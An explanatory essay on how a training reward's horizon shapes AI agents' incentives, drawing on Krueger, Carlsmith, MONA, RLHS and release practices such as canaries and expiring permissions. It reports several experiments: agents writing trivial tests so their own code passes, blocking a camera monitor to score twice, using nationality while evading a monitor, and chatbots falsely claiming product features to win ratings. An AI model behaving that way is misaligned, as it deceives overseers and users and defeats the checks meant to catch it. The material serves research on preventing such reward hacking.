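| Gave last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that takes earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithms to count only the current round, so an agent passes their test if it learns to take. If it learns to give, it fails, because later effects have influenced training against the designer's intention.

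Agents trained with a simple policy gradient method almost always passed. Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, failed in 10 of 30 runs. In the failed runs that Krueger and colleagues describe in detail, the agent gave about 80% to 90% of the time.

This can happen because the average reward for an action also depends on which days the agent chose it. In Carlsmith's game, suppose today's choice matches yesterday's 80% of the time and both choices are equally common overall. Giving then earns an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, and taking earns 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, although taking would have added a point on any particular day. With these payoffs, giving has the higher average whenever the choices match more than 55% of the time.

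The Q-learning result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent with an invented memory of a bad experience with taking, and in a state where it had just given. Without this kind of start, it always learned to take. But in some of the runs where it failed to learn this, it still failed when they extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. So a designer can set the horizon to one round and still be wrong about what training rewards, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with large models.

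### When code carries effects between episodes

The code in a project's shared repository can play the same role as the 10 points. Suppose a developer trains an agent on chains of ten coding tasks and rewards it each time a reviewer approves its work. The agent starts each task with no memory of the earlier ones, but the code from those tasks remains. Careless work on the second task can make approval less likely on the third, as Pan and colleagues' results on agents that inherit their own broken code suggest.

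If the developer credits each approval only to the task that earned it, a simple policy gradient method ignores this connection, just as it ignores the gift. Training would take the connection into account if every task in the chain received credit for how the chain turned out. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang et al., 2026) does this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. When an agent's context fills up with old search results, it can clear everything except its notes on progress and confirmed facts, which starts a new episode. Training computes one reward at the end, based on whether the final answer is correct and the format valid, and copies it to every earlier episode.

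An agent that clears its context three times goes through four intuitive episodes but only one incentivized episode. If it writes down a wrong fact in the first episode and this makes the final answer wrong, training penalises all four. These resets are not human reviews, and Zhu and colleagues did not train on code. But a developer could use the same method on a chain of pull requests, and it would reward effects across nine handoffs even if a person approved every step.

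Effects can also carry over through an agent's memory even when the environment resets. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent attempts the same task several times, starting fresh each time but keeping the full transcript of its earlier attempts. The evaluation sums regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour, over all attempts. Training on that total would reward an agent for spending its first attempt exploring if this improved its later attempts enough.

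Training can also reward later effects when a developer chooses between trained models. Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from the current round, yet large populations often learned to give. Giving puts an agent in a better position for the next round, which can raise its score when the algorithm compares agents and so lead the algorithm to copy it. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this more likely.

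A company could create similar pressure without meaning to. It might train several versions of a coding model on review scores, release them to different customers, and keep the version that led to the fewest complaints after six months. The training reward never included complaints, but the company still selected a version based on its later effects. If the company trains further from that version, the effects of that choice carry forward.

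Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from training, depending on the details. Picking the best of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, while a training run makes a very large number of adjustments. Population-based training is stronger than a company's occasional choice because it copies and compares agents many times within one run.

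Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which agents rotate through copies of the environment so that each usually inherits the consequences of another agent's choices. Giving fell to near the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and very frequent comparisons. For coding agents, this would mean starting each training task from code that a different agent had left.

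The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training had produced more accurate predictions of what readers would click and larger changes in the readers' interests. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable when the copies diverge, because the best behaviour may then differ between them. Copies of a repository also diverge as agents work on them. To prevent carry-over in training, a developer could instead start every task from a fixed snapshot of the code, but the agent would then get no practice at dealing with the effects of its own earlier work.

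### What a reward for approval leaves out

Suppose the April agent can fix the billing code in two ways. The quick fix divides by thirty. The careful fix uses the real length of the month and adds a test for each length, so the engineer has more to read. She scores the quick fix 10 and the careful one 9. Over the next year, complaints and repairs cost the company the equivalent of 6 points for the quick fix and 1 point for the careful one.

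| | Review score | Later cost | Score minus later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Careful fix | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Training that stops at the review favours the quick fix by one point, although the careful fix is better by four points overall. The quick fix scores higher because its review is slightly shorter and training leaves out the later harm rather than rewarding it.

Leaving later effects out of the reward also has a benefit. If an agent deliberately left a fault in the code so that a later agent would earn approval for repairing it, training would not reward the first agent for that approval. But training would not reward an agent for preventing a fault either. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences also has no incentive to preserve them, and may change them by accident.

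If both fixes scored 10, training would favour neither, and the agent would choose between them according to its existing habits. If the engineer had thought of 31 May and marked the quick fix down to 5, training would favour the careful one without waiting for May. So a reward that ends at the checkpoint can still teach the agent to consider later effects, but only those the reviewer foresees.

Selection between versions can change how much later harm occurs. With the same numbers, suppose version A chooses the quick fix nine times in ten and version B five times in ten. A has the higher average review score, 9.9 against 9.5, but its work causes an average of 5.5 points of later harm, compared with 3.5 for B. A company that compares review scores would keep A, though it would keep B if it waited for the complaints. By then, a newer model may have replaced both.

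Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong pay incentives for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. The employer may do better with a fixed wage if the employee would do some of the unmeasured work anyway. The comparison is loose because a model doesn't divide a working day between tasks. But it may have learned careful habits from the code it was trained on, and strong reward for quick approval could weaken them.

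Some evidence of this pattern in training comes from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), which simulates a grocery wholesaler where an agent buys stock for 90 days. When the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may cut its orders weeks later. Each morning starts a new conversation, with only the agent's notes and the business records carried over. The simulation grades the agent once, after the last day, on how much the value of the business has changed.

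When Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on scores for restocking individual items, the daily scores rose and the 90-day result fell. This is an early result from one simulation, but it has the same structure as the billing example. They then trained the model by letting it continue from situations that other models had reached partway through the 90 days. On a business it had not seen before, it broke its commitments to protect customers from shortages 1.0 times per run instead of 5.8. The share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Profit rose by an average of $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance.

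### Goals that training never rewarded

The reward horizon does not determine the goal horizon, as the gold coin example showed. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model might acquire a goal about outcomes after the incentivized episode (a "beyond-episode goal") without being rewarded for it.

The simplest reason a model might pursue effects beyond the checkpoint is that most goals have no time limit. A developer who gives a model five minutes for each maths problem may produce a model whose goal is to solve the problem, with no five-minute limit. Similarly, the most natural description of the April task is "make the invoices right", which also covers May. Limiting a goal to one episode takes extra work, and developers may not know how to do it or may not want to.

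A model may also learn its limits in units other than calendar time. It might learn to finish a task within a hundred clicks because that was the limit in training. If a user takes a week to answer each question, a hundred clicks can last for months, and a goal that stayed within a training episode would then extend far beyond the length of one.

Carlsmith also considers what happens if a model reflects on its own motives. A model with a tangle of habits related to collecting coins might conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible, for ever. Some people have come to care about the very distant future through similar reflection. But Carlsmith notes that many people never do this, that a model may not need to do it to work well, and that reflecting on short-term habits need not produce a long-term goal.

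Training itself might also lengthen a model's goal. A scheming model performs well for the sake of a long-range goal, so training could favour that goal. But training changes a model in tiny steps toward higher reward, and extending a short-term goal slightly further into the future may not increase the reward at all. Carlsmith compares lengthening a goal this way to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He doesn't rule it out, because people's intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as they were about the evolution of the eye.

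Models may not develop goals that extend beyond the episode, mainly because training penalises them for pursuing such goals at the cost of reward, as with the model that wrote an appeal instead of solving its maths problem. Developers can also search for these goals. For example, they could offer a coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it not to accept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method if developers use it before the model understands that it is in training. However, it is uncertain how thorough developers would be, and training often leaves in place behaviour that earns slightly less than the maximum reward.

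These penalties don't distinguish between good and bad distant goals. An agent that gives up a review point to write the careful fix, because it wants the invoices to be right for years, loses reward just as an agent that gives up a point for a harmful distant goal does. If an agent already has a distant goal and can pursue it without losing points at review, training doesn't correct it, whatever the goal is.

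In the wholesaler simulation, only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Poor deliveries could drive customers away in 323 runs by nine models. In 21.4% of those runs, the agents wrote down that their own shortfalls had caused the falling orders, and in 3.7% they did so and also protected all six customers within three mornings. Models that pursued distant outcomes strongly and competently should have done better. But an agent that cannot plan ahead behaves much like one that does not care about later effects, so these results are better evidence of the models' abilities than of their goals.

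### How a short horizon affects influence over reviewers

An agent may also be able to change the preferences of the people whose judgments it is trained on. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether a shorter optimization horizon, which is similar to the reward horizon, removes the incentive to do so.

A checkpoint removes some incentives, because some kinds of influence take time to build. An engineer may come to trust an agent over twenty pull requests and read the twenty-first less carefully. If training rewards each pull request separately, the rewards for the first twenty don't include the benefit of this trust on the twenty-first.

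Other kinds of influence become worthwhile only over a longer period. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he objects, and the reward is −100. He then comes to believe the theories, and the reward is +100 for each further step. The system breaks even after two steps and gains from the third, so with a horizon of one step it has no incentive to start. They also prove that, in a broad class of simple models with two possible sets of preferences, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence if the person would give a higher average reward once changed.

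A short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the recommendations less later. A system that counts only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it because the lost trust eventually lowers the reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that changing the horizon alone can't be guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

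In code review, the closest equivalent to clickbait is a description that makes a change sound more complete than it is. It can win approval, but an engineer who later finds out may read the agent's next ten changes more suspiciously. If training counts only the approval, that suspicion does not reduce the agent's reward. Carroll and colleagues warn that training on human ratings may lead language models to win over the rater by flattery, by sounding authoritative or by hiding information, all of which can work within a single episode. Agents do sometimes describe changes they have not made, but we cannot tell from a count of such descriptions whether rewarding approval encourages them.

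## Should training reward a reviewer's forecast or the actual outcome?

If the developer rewards the billing agent when the engineer approves its work, wrong invoices in May won't reduce the agent's reward unless the engineer foresees them. The developer could instead wait and base the reward on what happens in May. The agent would then have a reason to get thirty-one-day months right, but the reward horizon would grow from an afternoon to several weeks, and the case for short episodes depends partly on a short horizon.

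Waiting for the outcome also means measuring it, and the measurement may be poor. Suppose the company counts complaints. An agent can reduce them by charging the right amount, or by showing only a total on the invoice, so that customers can't check it. If 100 customers are charged the wrong amount, and half complain when the invoice lists the days but only a tenth when it doesn't, removing the list prevents 40 complaints without correcting any charges. An engineer who read that change in April might well have asked why the list was removed.

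*Foresight approval* rewards an action based on an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, made before anyone sees the outcome. *Hindsight feedback* is given after the evaluator has seen the outcome, real or simulated. Researchers have tested both, and the results differ mainly because of what the agent could distort.

### A forecast in place of the outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method called myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval. It is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step reward hacks, which are strategies that earn a high reward but that the designers don't want. They need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent could write weak tests in one step and careless code that passes them in the next.

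In a task with *T* steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step *i* that leads to the highest expected total of all rewards from then on:

r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

A reward at the last step therefore strengthens whatever the agent did at the first step to prepare for it. Short-sighted optimization keeps only the first term, r(i). This removes the benefit of preparing a trick, but also the benefit of useful preparation, such as reading the billing code before editing it. MONA restores some of that benefit by adding an approval term, A(i), for how much the overseer thinks the action improves the prospects of the task:

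r(i) + A(i)

The developer records a run, splits it into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and trains on each step separately. The overseer can take as long as she likes over her forecast and even commission research, but she must not base it on what the action led to. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes the standard as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

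A forecast can help even if it is inaccurate. In the earlier example, the engineer scored the quick billing fix 10 and the careful one 9, and the later harm was 6 points for the quick fix and 1 point for the careful one. Suppose she forecasts harm of 3 points and 1 point and subtracts them from her scores. The quick fix then gets 7 and the careful one 8, so training favours the careful fix even though she forecast only half of the quick fix's harm.

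### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what training gives an agent an incentive to control, which they define as anything that the agent's action can affect and that in turn affects the reward for that action. Under ordinary training, this includes every later situation and reward until the end of the task. Under MONA, it includes only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent gains nothing at step *i* from preparing a trick that raises its reward at a later step.

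The size of a step determines what this rules out. If a step is a whole pull request, the April agent gains nothing from making a later agent's work easier to get approved. But it can still write weak tests and then weak code, because both happen within the same step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

Even with small steps, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will never use a multi-step trick. The agent might find one by accident if the first step earns a good reward on its own, or it might have acquired a long-term goal that this training never rewarded.

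Ordinary training also has a limited horizon. If every training task lasts an hour, neither method rewards a trick that benefits the agent only a month later. MONA changes what the agent can gain within that hour, so it becomes more important as developers train on longer tasks.

### An agent that writes its own tests

One of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues resembles the billing task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a small programming problem and then code to solve it. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The final score is the share of the first model's own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length.

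After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the code passed them all, but it couldn't sort anything. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

Both agents received the same scores for the same behaviour, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the later success of the code. The ordinary agent ended training with higher scores but did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

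The experiment is somewhat artificial. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have solved most of the problems without training. Each task also had only two steps, far fewer than a coding agent usually takes to prepare a pull request. The experiment shows that the trick can arise in training and that removing the later credit can prevent it, but it doesn't show how often the trick would arise in ordinary development.

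The ordinary agent's work would look better to a reviewer who saw only the test results, because all ten of its tests pass. A reviewer who read the tests would see the problem at once, because all ten are identical. It would be harder to notice that a set of tests covered only thirty-day months.

### How good the forecast has to be

Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the forecast in a toy game on a four-by-four board. The agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push in both. If the intended route takes 10 moves and blocking the camera takes 25, the agent earns 0.9 points for the first and 1.75 for the second.

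The researchers calculated approval from a program that plays the game as intended, then added random errors to the approval. They also varied the training horizon, which is the number of moves ahead that count in training, from one to the full 50. With perfect approval, the agent played as intended at a horizon of one move but learned to block the camera at longer horizons. With more errors in the approval, it needed a longer horizon to play well. Even with large errors, it performed strongly at some horizon without blocking the camera.

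That is encouraging, because no real overseer is perfect. However, the researchers could see which horizon worked because they already knew the trick. When they changed the game to require more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. A developer who doesn't know what tricks exist can't tell how many steps they take, and would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

The errors in this game were also random, but reviewers may all make the same mistake. If some of ten engineers overestimate the harm from dividing by thirty and others underestimate it, their average forecast may still be about right. Averaging won't correct their forecasts if none of them thinks of 31 May.

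A company also has no program that does billing perfectly and can score every step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a more realistic kind of approval in the same game. Two small models learned from recorded games to predict how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

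| Training | Used the trick | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the original team released, so they don't independently confirm its findings. Heath's own runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might improve the agent's play or bring the trick back, so the zero result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

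### When approval came from outcomes

Trying out what happens next seems a natural way to improve a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third task, in which a language model summarises an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. They wanted the decision to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it.

The scoring also had a deliberate flaw. An applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded answer 70% of the time, and their nationality predicted it every time. An agent gains 1 point for the rewarded answer and loses 1 point for any other, so it can average at most 0.4 points per decision if it ignores nationality and 1 point if it uses nationality.

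With ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing wrong. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the agent's performance, which confirmed that nationality was influencing its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, and the results for ordinary training stayed much the same, so the monitor had little effect in this task.

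The researchers then kept MONA's one-step training but changed the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a separate decision model that was not being trained, let it accept or reject the applicant, and used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The unwanted strategy came back. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could still get a higher reward by writing summaries that steered the other model towards the rewarded answer.

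This happened even though the training was as short-sighted as before. The theorem assumes that approval doesn't depend on what the action leads to, and testing the summary on another model broke that assumption. This is one result from a simulated task with a deliberately flawed score, but the cause is general. Training on outcomes rewards whatever the score rewards, including things the designer forbade.

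Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The billing examples here are illustrations.

| Where the approval comes from | What it could mean for the billing fix |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | The engineer approves a step only if she could continue from it |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is, without planning the rest herself | She estimates how the fix will work over the next year |
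| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | She asks a team of accountants, or a market where people bet on the result |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality | She takes the later billing decisions herself and scores the results |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent runs a simulated year of billing and she scores the results |
| The overseer uses the real outcome | She waits a year and counts the complaints |

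The last row describes ordinary reinforcement learning. The third row has a less obvious problem. People betting on complaints might notice that a shorter invoice will prevent complaints and bet accordingly. The engineer would then reward the shorter invoice without knowing why it scored well.

### The case for hindsight

Forecasts can go wrong in the opposite way, because an agent can raise a forecast by making its work sound better than it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or a course. Each chatbot sees a table of facts about three options, but the user can't see the table, so a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, has to ask the chatbot.

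If a customer rates a chatbot at the end of the conversation, her rating depends on what she expects to happen, and the chatbot's answers shape that expectation. If she wants an 8K television and the chatbot falsely tells her that one has 8K, it gets a good rating. Liang and colleagues propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before the rating, such as whether the television she bought met her requirement. The chatbot's claims don't affect whether the television has 8K, so an exaggeration that raises a rating given at the end of the conversation lowers one given after the outcome is shown.

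They used a language model in place of both the customer and the evaluator, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each of the three tasks. They scored the real value to the customer as 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product failed to meet her requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 gets 0.8. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings for the shopping task, satisfaction rose while real value fell below zero. When they trained it with simulated outcomes instead, both rose.

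The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped from lists of products with assigned requirements. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
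| Real value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so a reviewer at that checkpoint could not have told them apart. This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of foresight reward, a quick rating from someone who knows only what the agent told her. It is weaker evidence against a careful forecast, because the engineer can read the code and run tests, while the customer couldn't look up the resolution. The outcome in this experiment was also a single fact that the chatbot couldn't change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may be too simple for processes with many stages.

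Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering an evaluator is a single-step trick, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent. They think hindsight feedback risks bringing back multi-step tricks, citing the loan experiment as an example. For future systems that people can't reliably evaluate, they expect that using forecasts will be safer, and that single-step tricks can be addressed in other ways, such as with tools that help the overseer judge each step. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may reduce performance and developers can still usually detect and correct bad behaviour.

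The two results are compatible. In the shopping task, the outcome was reliable and the chatbot could distort the forecast. In the loan task, the forecast was crude, but it didn't reward the agent for using nationality, and the outcome score did. A developer choosing between forecast and outcome should therefore ask which one the agent can more easily influence. A script that compares each invoice with the contract would be a fairly safe outcome measure because it is hard to manipulate, while a count of complaints is easier to distort.

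### Changing a score after the fact

A developer might try to combine the two by rewarding the agent at approval and correcting the reward later. Suppose the April fix earns 10 points, and in June, after the complaints, the developer lowers the score to 4 and trains on April's work again. Carlsmith points out that later editing an episode's reward can extend the incentivized episode. The second update depends on what happened in May, so training pushes the model to care about May, even though the company still treats the pull request as the whole episode. If the developer can correct any score for up to two years, the incentivized episode can last two years.

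The correction would make the agent more careful about long months, but it would also reward anything else that keeps the score from falling, including the invoice that customers can't check.

Carlsmith's second point is that a short episode can train a model to have long-range aims if the forecaster is good enough. An engineer who could perfectly predict a year of complaints on the day of the review would give the quick fix 4 points and the careful one 8, the same scores the company would reach by waiting a year. The model would get the same updates, with the same effect on its goals. Carlsmith still counts the episode as short, since the complaints haven't happened yet and can't have caused the update. But if an overseer rewards a model for steps that seem likely to raise long-term profit, and judges them well enough, the model that earns the most reward may be one that pursues long-term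 profit.

A second theorem from Farquhar and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. Given an ideal forecast of future rewards, MONA finds the best possible strategy for the whole task under the original scoring. If that scoring has a flaw, the best strategy exploits it. In the camera game, a perfect forecaster of points would approve of blocking the camera, because that leads to a second box. The researchers avoided this by basing approval on a program that played as intended. An engineer should likewise forecast whether the company would want the change if it fully understood the effects, rather than how many complaints will arrive.

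### Using later failures to teach reviewers

The company could also leave April's score alone and use the complaints to improve later reviews. It would add a test for thirty-one-day months and tell reviewing engineers to check the last day of the longest month. From June, an agent that divides by thirty would lose points on the day of the review. Each reward would still be set at the checkpoint, but the reviews would use what the company learned in May.

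The advantage over changing old scores is that a person decides what each outcome means. If complaints fell because an agent had removed the list of days from the invoice, the engineer could refuse to turn that into advice. None of the experiments discussed here tested this arrangement, but it resembles what Farquhar and colleagues call patching, or correcting the reward after noticing bad behaviour. They consider patching reasonable today if someone can notice the problem, design a correction and replace the agent before serious harm occurs.

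The company may not notice some mistakes because customers don't report them. Dividing the monthly price by thirty overcharges customers who cancel on 31 May, and they complain. The same code undercharges customers who cancel on 28 February, but they have no reason to complain about paying $28 for a full month that costs $30. If the new guidance only requires reviewers to check that nobody pays more than the monthly price, an agent can cap the charge at $30, pass the review and still undercharge in February. Training on that guidance discourages only the mistakes that customers report.

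The April mistake also affects later training because it changed the guidance, which changes the rewards of agents working in June. As with the gift in Carlsmith's game, a simple policy gradient method doesn't credit the June rewards to the April choice, but selection between models can. A company that keeps the model version whose work led to the fewest new rules would be selecting for later effects, even though it never changed an old score.

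Old work can cause the same problem if the developer stores it and scores it again under the new guidance. The April fix would then lose points for complaints it caused. The developer could avoid this by scoring only new work. Or it could divide its projects into two groups and use the failures in each group to improve the guidance for the other, so that no agent's mistakes affect its own score. However, each group's guidance is then based on fewer failures. If only the first group has had the problem with long months, its agents can keep earning full marks for dividing by thirty.

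An agent may also influence the guidance directly. If the agent that repairs the May invoices also writes the new test, it sets part of the company's standard for judging later agents. The test-writing experiment shows how bad the results can be when training credits a test's author for the code's success. With separate scores, the author gains nothing from a weak test, but an agent that wanted later agents to pass easily for another reason could still write one. The engineer can reduce the risk by writing the test herself or having another person check what it covers.

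Better guidance also makes the engineer a better forecaster, so Carlsmith's second point applies here. The more accurately she predicts a change's effects, the more her approval resembles a reward for the effects themselves, and the less we can infer from the short episode about how far ahead the agent's goals extend.

The company can at least check whether its agents have learned the general rule or only how to pass the test. Once someone has noticed the February mistake, the developer could train on the test for long months and hold out the February test. If agents pass the long-month test but fail the February one, they have learned to avoid one complaint without learning how long a month is.

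## Which later checks can catch what the checkpoint missed?

After the engineer approves a change, the company can rerun old tests on it, release it to a few customers first, watch it for a while, withdraw it, let its permissions lapse, or have someone reread the code months later. These measures catch different defects after different delays.

### Tests that accumulate

The company can keep the tests from each accepted task and run all of them on every later change. These tests catch a change that breaks something an earlier task needed within minutes. In SWE-Maintain, agents that built on their own code did worse mainly when that code already failed earlier tests, so this check covers a common kind of damage.

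A test can also cover future dates. The engineer could run the billing function for all 1,461 cancellation dates over four years and check that nobody pays more than the monthly price and that anyone who stays until the last day pays the full price. The test would take about a second and would fail for both 31 May and 28 February, but somebody has to know the rule to write it.

Old tests can also preserve mistakes. If an agent's tests pass only when the function bills for nine days, but the customer owes for ten, correcting the function will make a test fail. An agent told to keep all tests passing may then undo the correction.

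Some behaviour is hard to test before release. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, warns that testing a billing system with artificial traffic can be dangerous, because the system might send requests to card companies that then charge real customers. Leaving out those requests avoids the danger, but that part of the system then goes untested.

### Release to a few customers first

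In a canary release, some of the traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one, and engineers compare the two. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers who look only at the total might mistake that 1% for ordinary errors, so they have to measure the two groups separately.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They want strong canaries in place as AI writes more code, although they had not yet seen code quality fall.

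Amazon Web Services (2021) describes a release process that combines canaries with waiting periods. Code review is the last manual approval. The new version first goes to a single machine or similarly small unit that handles at most 10% of requests in a region or part of one. The process then waits at least an hour before extending the release, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days.

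During the waits, software monitors failed requests, slow responses, processor load and errors in the logs. If an alarm goes off, the software restores the previous version, often before an engineer starts to respond. A wait can also have a minimum number of requests, so that a night with little traffic does not count as a successful trial.

Five days is enough to reveal defects that ordinary use triggers often. But of the ten latent bugs in the earlier model, only about 0.5 would surface on average in that time, even with all traffic on the new version.

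A canary release is even less useful to a small company. If 20 customers cancel each day and 5% of them are on the new version, one cancellation a day tests the billing change. A fault that affects one cancellation in 50 then has about a 25% chance of appearing within two weeks.

The $31 invoice would not set off any of these alarms, because the program runs quickly and reports no error. An alarm for charges above the monthly price would go off on 31 May, before customers complained, but it would miss the undercharge in February.

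Staged release also protects only against changes that go through the stages. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, released its software gradually, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), such changes caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025 and one of about 25 minutes on 5 December that affected 28% of the applications it serves.

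Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically. Its programs also keep using the last good configuration when they cannot read a new one. This fallback matters for failures like Google's in June 2025, which a staged release did not catch.

### Undoing a change

Rolling back to the previous version limits the harm once another check has found a fault, but it doesn't detect faults itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) asks reviewers to consider, before they approve a change, whether it can be rolled back safely, since new code may write data that the old code cannot read. AWS also notes in its guidance that engineers can put a new feature behind a flag and switch it off without rolling back the rest of the release.

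Rollback gets harder as other work comes to depend on the change. By 31 May, the refund feature uses the April function. If the company restores its March code for cancellations, refunds will call a function that no longer exists. The engineer has to withdraw both features or write a repair, which needs its own review. Neither option corrects the invoices customers have already paid.

### Access that expires by default

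Unused permissions cause no errors, so the alarms will not detect them. The company can instead give each permission an end date. If the agent's payment key expired when the two-hour test ended, a thief would have at most two hours to use it instead of ninety days.

The company could make the billing program's permission to send money expire after thirty days unless someone renews it. If the company stops automatic refunds in July and nobody renews the permission, it will expire by the end of August, though a bug introduced in early August might still be able to use it. Amazon Web Services also recommends continuously comparing the permissions an account holds with those it uses and removing the unused ones, which doesn't depend on anyone remembering why a permission exists.

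Expiry can also break working systems. An automatic cleanup may remove a permission after three idle months even though a program needs it once a year to file a tax return. If refunds stop working because nobody renewed a permission, the team may switch to automatic renewal, which brings back the original problem. Expiry also does nothing about harm done while the permission is valid.

After an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon began requiring peer review for production access. Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Peer review should help with permissions that are too broad from the start, but not with those the company later stops needing.

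### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Another response to failures that get past review is to require more review. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts the lost orders at 120,000 for an incident on 2 March and 6.3 million for one on 5 March.

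Accounts of AI's role differ. Roytburg cites the Financial Times, which saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The earlier version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the later version did not. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV reports that Amazon's coding assistant Q contributed to the incident on 2 March, which may be the same incident.

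According to Amazon, an outdated wiki page was part of the cause. The page was presumably right when someone wrote it, but it became harmful later because nobody updated it. The billing agent's saved note about thirty-day months could cause trouble in the same way.

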